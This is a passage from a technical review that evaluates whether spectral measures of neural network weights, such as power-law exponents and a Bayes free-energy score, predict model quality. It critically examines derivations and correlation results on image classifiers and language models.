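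Among models with well-chosen settings, heavier tails went with higher BLEU. Including networks with learning rates of 1.5 and 2.0 reversed the overall trend, though the original trend could still hold within groups. Yang and colleagues conclude that the theory applies to well-trained models. But a user who has only the weights can't easily tell whether a model is well trained, and finding that out is one of the main reasons to compute the measure.

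They also applied the measures to 51 public models in eight families, including BERT and GPT-2, and scored each measure by whether larger models in a family had lower values. The shape measures did better than the norms, but none correlated strongly with model size. In a set of 24 small BERT models, the cut-off rate correctly ranked wider models as better but wrongly ranked shallower ones as better. Stable rank did badly because it grows with the width of a matrix regardless of what the model has learned.

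*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) gives a counterexample. It replaced the normalisation in transformers with a function that limits the size of the activations. At the largest scale tested, 118 million training tokens, 92.2% of the modified model's layers had a power-law exponent below 6, compared with 63.6% for the standard model. These exponents suggested that the modified model would generalise better, but its validation loss was 27.9% higher.

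### A score from the final layer

Wilson and colleagues tried to explain why spectra predict quality at all. Let Φ be the matrix of features that reach the final layer, with one row per training example, and let Y hold the training labels. Suppose the final weights W were random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero. One can then calculate how probable it is that ΦW, plus a little noise, equals Y. The negative logarithm of this probability is the Bayes free energy, and a low value means that the features make the true labels easy to produce. Up to scaling and constants, it is

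ρ·trace(YᵀK⁻¹Y) + log det K, where K = ΦΦᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity

Here ρ sets how small the random weights typically are. Wilson and colleagues write it as λ, but it is not the decay coefficient. The trace is large when fitting the labels requires large weights, and the determinant is large when the features could also fit many other sets of labels.

Calculating this requires the training data. To remove the data, Wilson and colleagues make three assumptions:

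- The network fits its training targets exactly, so ΦW = Y.
- W is the smallest matrix that does so.
- Φ and Y both have rank m, the number of outputs.

Then W determines the features through Φ = YW⁺, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. As the noise goes to zero, the trace becomes the energy of W, and the part of log det K that depends on the features becomes −log det(WᵀW). The remaining terms depend only on the labels, so they cancel when one compares models trained on the same data. Let A be the ordinary average of the m squared singular values of W and G their geometric mean, the m-th root of their product. The score is

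F = ½ρA − ½ ln G + ½ ln(2π/ρ)

The assumptions describe a regression network that has memorised its training targets. Large language models usually don't reach zero training loss, and they have more outputs than features, so Wilson and colleagues use a second version of the score based on WWᵀ. They concede that this version is not strictly comparable between models of different widths, and the language models they compare differ in width. Support for using the score on these models therefore has to come from empirical results.

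### What the score measures

To compare finished models, Wilson and colleagues choose the ρ that makes F smallest. The derivative of F with respect to ρ is A/2 − 1/(2ρ), which is zero at ρ = 1/A. Substituting this value gives

F = ½ ln(A/G) + ½(1 + ln 2π)

The last term is a constant, about 1.42, so the score is half the log of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of the squared singular values. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, and the two are equal only if all the singular values are equal, so a flat spectrum has the lowest possible score. If any of the m singular values is zero, the geometric mean is zero and the score is infinite.

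| Spectrum | Score above the minimum |
|---|---|
| All singular values equal | 0 |
| Power law with a = 3 (1,000 values) | 0.09 |
| One singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 | 0.32 |
| Large random square matrix | 0.50 |
| Power law with a = 2 (1,000 values) | 0.51 |
| Power law with a = 1.5 (1,000 values) | 2.7 |
| Any singular value equal to zero | infinite |

Lower scores should mean better models, so among these power laws the lightest tail scores best. Low rank also raises the score. If decay shrinks 1% of a layer's singular values to a ten-thousandth of their size, the score rises by about 0.09, as much as the difference between a flat spectrum and a power law with a = 3.

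Weight decay raises an ordinary classifier's score for a reason unrelated to its quality. With the usual softmax loss, adding the same number to every class's output changes no prediction, so the gradient has no component along that output direction and only decay acts on it. If the sum of ηλ over training is T, the singular value along this direction shrinks by a factor of about e^(−T), and the score rises by about T/m, where m is the number of classes. With T = 10, the rise is 0.01 for 1,000 classes and 1.0 for ten.

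### How well the score ranks models

Wilson and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the score and accuracy, where −1 would mean that a lower score always went with higher accuracy. The correlation was −0.71 for image classifiers in the public library torchvision, leaving out vision transformers and models that use dropout (randomly switching off units) just before the final layer. It was −0.66 for six Pythia models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

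With only six models, these correlations are weak evidence. A random ordering would do at least as well about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. Larger models in both series are generally more accurate, so ranking them by parameter count would probably work at least as well.

The image models allow a comparison with the older measures, all of which should also have negative correlations with accuracy:

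| Image models | Free-energy score | Energy | σ_1² | Weighted exponent | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, weights from the 2021 study | 0.48 | −0.88 | −0.89 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
| Current weights, no dropout or vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Current weights, dropout models | 0.00 | −0.42 | −0.66 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Current weights, vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

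No measure works in every row. The free-energy score has the wrong sign on the 2021 weights, mainly because of VGG, which uses dropout. The norms and the weighted exponent did well on those weights but have the wrong sign on the current ones. Even among the ResNets, the correlation for energy went from −1.00 on the 2021 weights to +0.50 on the current ones. The plain exponent has the wrong sign in three rows and almost no correlation in the other.

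Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights may be over-regularised. Another likely cause is weaker weight decay. Torchvision retrained its three deepest ResNets with a new recipe that uses about a fifth of the old weight decay, and kept the original weights for the two shallowest. Weaker decay leaves larger weights, so the deeper, more accurate models now have the larger norms.

The shape of the final layer also affects the free-energy score. A random final layer with 1,000 outputs scores 0.45 above the minimum if it receives 1,024 features and 0.14 above if it receives 2,208. The four DenseNets in torchvision have 1,024, 1,664, 1,920 and 2,208 features, and their accuracy rises in that order. Untrained random layers of the same shapes would therefore rank these models perfectly, while the trained weights give a correlation of −0.80. Shape cannot explain everything, because the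 score ranks all five ResNets correctly even though three share one final-layer shape and the other two share another.

### Larger κ means a lighter tail

Wilson and colleagues connect the score with heavy tails by assuming that the squared singular values follow the High-Temperature Marchenko–Pastur model, in which κ is the strength of eigenvalue repulsion. For large x, their version of the density falls as a power of x times e^(−βx), and the exponent of x increases with κ. A larger κ therefore gives a heavier tail at a fixed β, and they call κ/β the heaviness of the spectrum.

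But the average squared singular value in this model is κ/(2γβ), where γ is the aspect ratio. Raising κ at fixed β therefore enlarges the whole matrix. To compare shapes, one has to hold the average fixed, and then the average of x² divided by the square of the average of x is

1 + γ + 2γ/κ

A larger κ means a more even spectrum. As κ goes to infinity, the spectrum approaches the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law, which has no heavy tail. For γ = 0.5, the participation ratio is 29% of its maximum at κ = 0.5, 50% at κ = 2 and 67% as κ goes to infinity.

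Wilson and colleagues prove two results about the score, both for spectra that extend down to zero:

- For a fixed κ, the score is lowest when κ/β = 2γ/ρ. At this ratio the average squared singular value is 1/ρ, so the "optimal heaviness" sets the scale of the matrix and not the shape of its tail.
- Along this optimal ratio, the score falls steadily as κ rises. For γ = 0.5, it is 1.08 above the minimum at κ = 0.5, 0.35 at κ = 2 and 0.15 in the limit.

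The theory therefore favours light tails. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the Marchenko–Pastur law has the lowest score, but reply that random-looking weights can't fit a complex training set. In their view, the best network is the one closest to Marchenko–Pastur among those that fit the data. This position is reasonable, but it reverses the original claim that a heavier tail is itself a sign of quality. The Pythia models are consistent with the new claim, since their final layers kept κ/β near its optimum during training while κ rose and the test loss fell.

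### Tracking a single training run

The score's highest correlations come from following one network over time. For a ResNet-50, the correlation between the score and test loss was 0.93 on CIFAR-100, using the final layer, and 0.98 on CIFAR-10, using a convolutional layer. For the final layers of Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. (They are positive because lower loss is better.)

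For the ResNets, these results depend on information from the test set. Wilson and colleagues set ρ to the value of 1/A at the epoch with the lowest test error and kept it fixed for the whole run. If the spectrum changes in scale but not in shape, so that A is c times its value at that epoch, the part of the score that depends on c is ½(c − ln c), which is lowest at c = 1. The score is therefore lowest at the epoch with the lowest test error, whatever the network has learned.

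Something close to this happened in the ResNets, where κ stayed nearly constant while κ/β fell. The same problem affects a test with random labels, in which the score and the test loss had a correlation of 0.82. Setting ρ to 1/A separately at each epoch needs no test data and leaves only the shape of the spectrum in the score, but the correlation for the image models then became very poor. Both choices of ρ worked for Pythia, so the language-model curves are better evidence, although in Pythia-12B the scores of most layers' query-key matrices moved in the opposite direction to quality.

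### What a spectrum leaves out

Shuffling the 1,000 outputs of an image classifier's final layer changes none of the layer's singular values, and so none of the measures discussed here, but it reduces accuracy to almost zero. Singular values give the strength of each of a layer's directions but not the directions themselves. A spectral measure can therefore predict a network's quality only if training has already found useful directions.

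Wang and colleagues showed how much this matters, using two-layer networks and artificial data. In their four training runs, accuracy did rise with the change in the spectrum:

| Training | Spectrum | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1 | unchanged | 0.61 |
| Gradient descent, η = 5 | unchanged | 0.64 |
| SGD, η = 22 | one outlier | 0.76 |
| Adam, η = 0.092 | heavy tail | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on labels that depended on five hidden directions in the input. With Adam, the span of the weights' 100 strongest directions came much closer to containing these five than with SGD or gradient descent, and the Adam network predicted better. But another network, trained with SGD, also ended with a heavy-tailed spectrum and had an R² of −0.48, worse than always predicting the average label. Random initial weights with extremely heavy-tailed entries can also produce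 a heavy-tailed spectrum before the network has learned anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that heavy tails help only when the weights' strong directions match the directions that determine the labels.

Heavy tails and accuracy can also have a common cause. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), smaller batches gave MiniAlexNet heavier tails and higher accuracy, but they also came with many more training steps, which would be expected to change both. Depth is another common cause in the model families above, as is the amount of training data in the translation experiments.

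Comparing architectures is even harder. Martin and colleagues found that exponents rise from about 2 to 5 through the convolutional layers of VGG networks, stay near 2 through most of the deepest ResNet, and vary erratically up to about 8 in DenseNets. They advise caution when comparing very different architectures.

Accuracy can be predicted from weights without measuring heavy tails, at least among networks of one kind. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained predictors on simple weight statistics from a collection of 120,000 small convolutional networks and reached an R² above 0.98.

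### Imposing heavy tails

If heavy tails cause good generalisation, a penalty that produces them should improve accuracy. Xiao and colleagues tested four such penalties, training each network for 200 epochs with SGD. One penalises the weighted exponent, and another penalises the stable rank. They derived the other two by treating the weights as random. For one, they assumed that the squared singular values follow a power law. For the other, they assumed that the largest squared singular value follows the Fréchet distribution, which describes the maximum of heavy-tailed data.

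| Penalty | Fully connected, KMNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.19% | 54.97% | 92.65% |
| Weight decay | 89.44% | 55.56% | 93.15% |
| Weighted exponent | 89.60% | 55.72% | 93.04% |
| Stable rank | 89.48% | 55.82% | 93.19% |
| Power law | 89.58% | 55.44% | 92.85% |
| Fréchet | 89.64% | 55.45% | 93.07% |

All four heavy-tail penalties did better than training without a penalty, but so did weight decay. The best of the four beat weight decay by 0.20, 0.26 and 0.04 percentage points, the last of which is four images in a test set of 10,000. On ResNet-18, three of the four did worse than weight decay. The stable-rank penalty also did best on LeNet5, a small convolutional network.

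The stable-rank penalty was the most consistent, but it doesn't test heavy tails specifically, because a matrix with one dominant singular value and a flat remainder has a very low stable rank and no heavy tail. The penalty also pushes in the opposite direction to the free-energy score, since making one direction dominate makes the spectrum less flat. The two approaches can't both be right about which property makes networks generalise, and the small gains in the table don't show which is wrong.

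### Bounds from compression

A heavy tail could also help generalisation by making a layer easier to compress. Xiao and colleagues cite Barsbey and colleagues (2021), who argue that networks with heavy-tailed weights are compressible and therefore generalise better. This argument extends the compression bounds for low-rank layers.

In wide layers, compression saves more than a constant factor only if a is at most 2, and most measured exponents are above 2.

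The bound is weak even when the exponent a is below 2. In the earlier example of a 512×512 layer with an energy of 512, 50,000 training examples and a margin of 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the best choice at a = 1.5 is to keep about 12 directions. This limits the generalisation gap to 99 percentage points. Lowering the limit to 50 points would take an exponent of about 1.3, but Martin and colleagues report that nearly all fitted exponents are between 1.5 and 5. The bound also improves as a falls below 2, the range that the current version of the theory associates with over-fitting.

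Xiao and colleagues cite another bound as a reason for their stable-rank penalty. It is proportional to the product of the layers' squared spectral norms times the sum of their stable ranks. Lowering the stable ranks improves this bound if the spectral norms stay the same. If the energies stay the same instead, halving every stable rank doubles every squared spectral norm, because each squared spectral norm equals the layer's energy divided by its stable rank. In a ten-layer network, the product then grows by a factor of 1,024 while the sum halves, which makes the bound 512 times larger.
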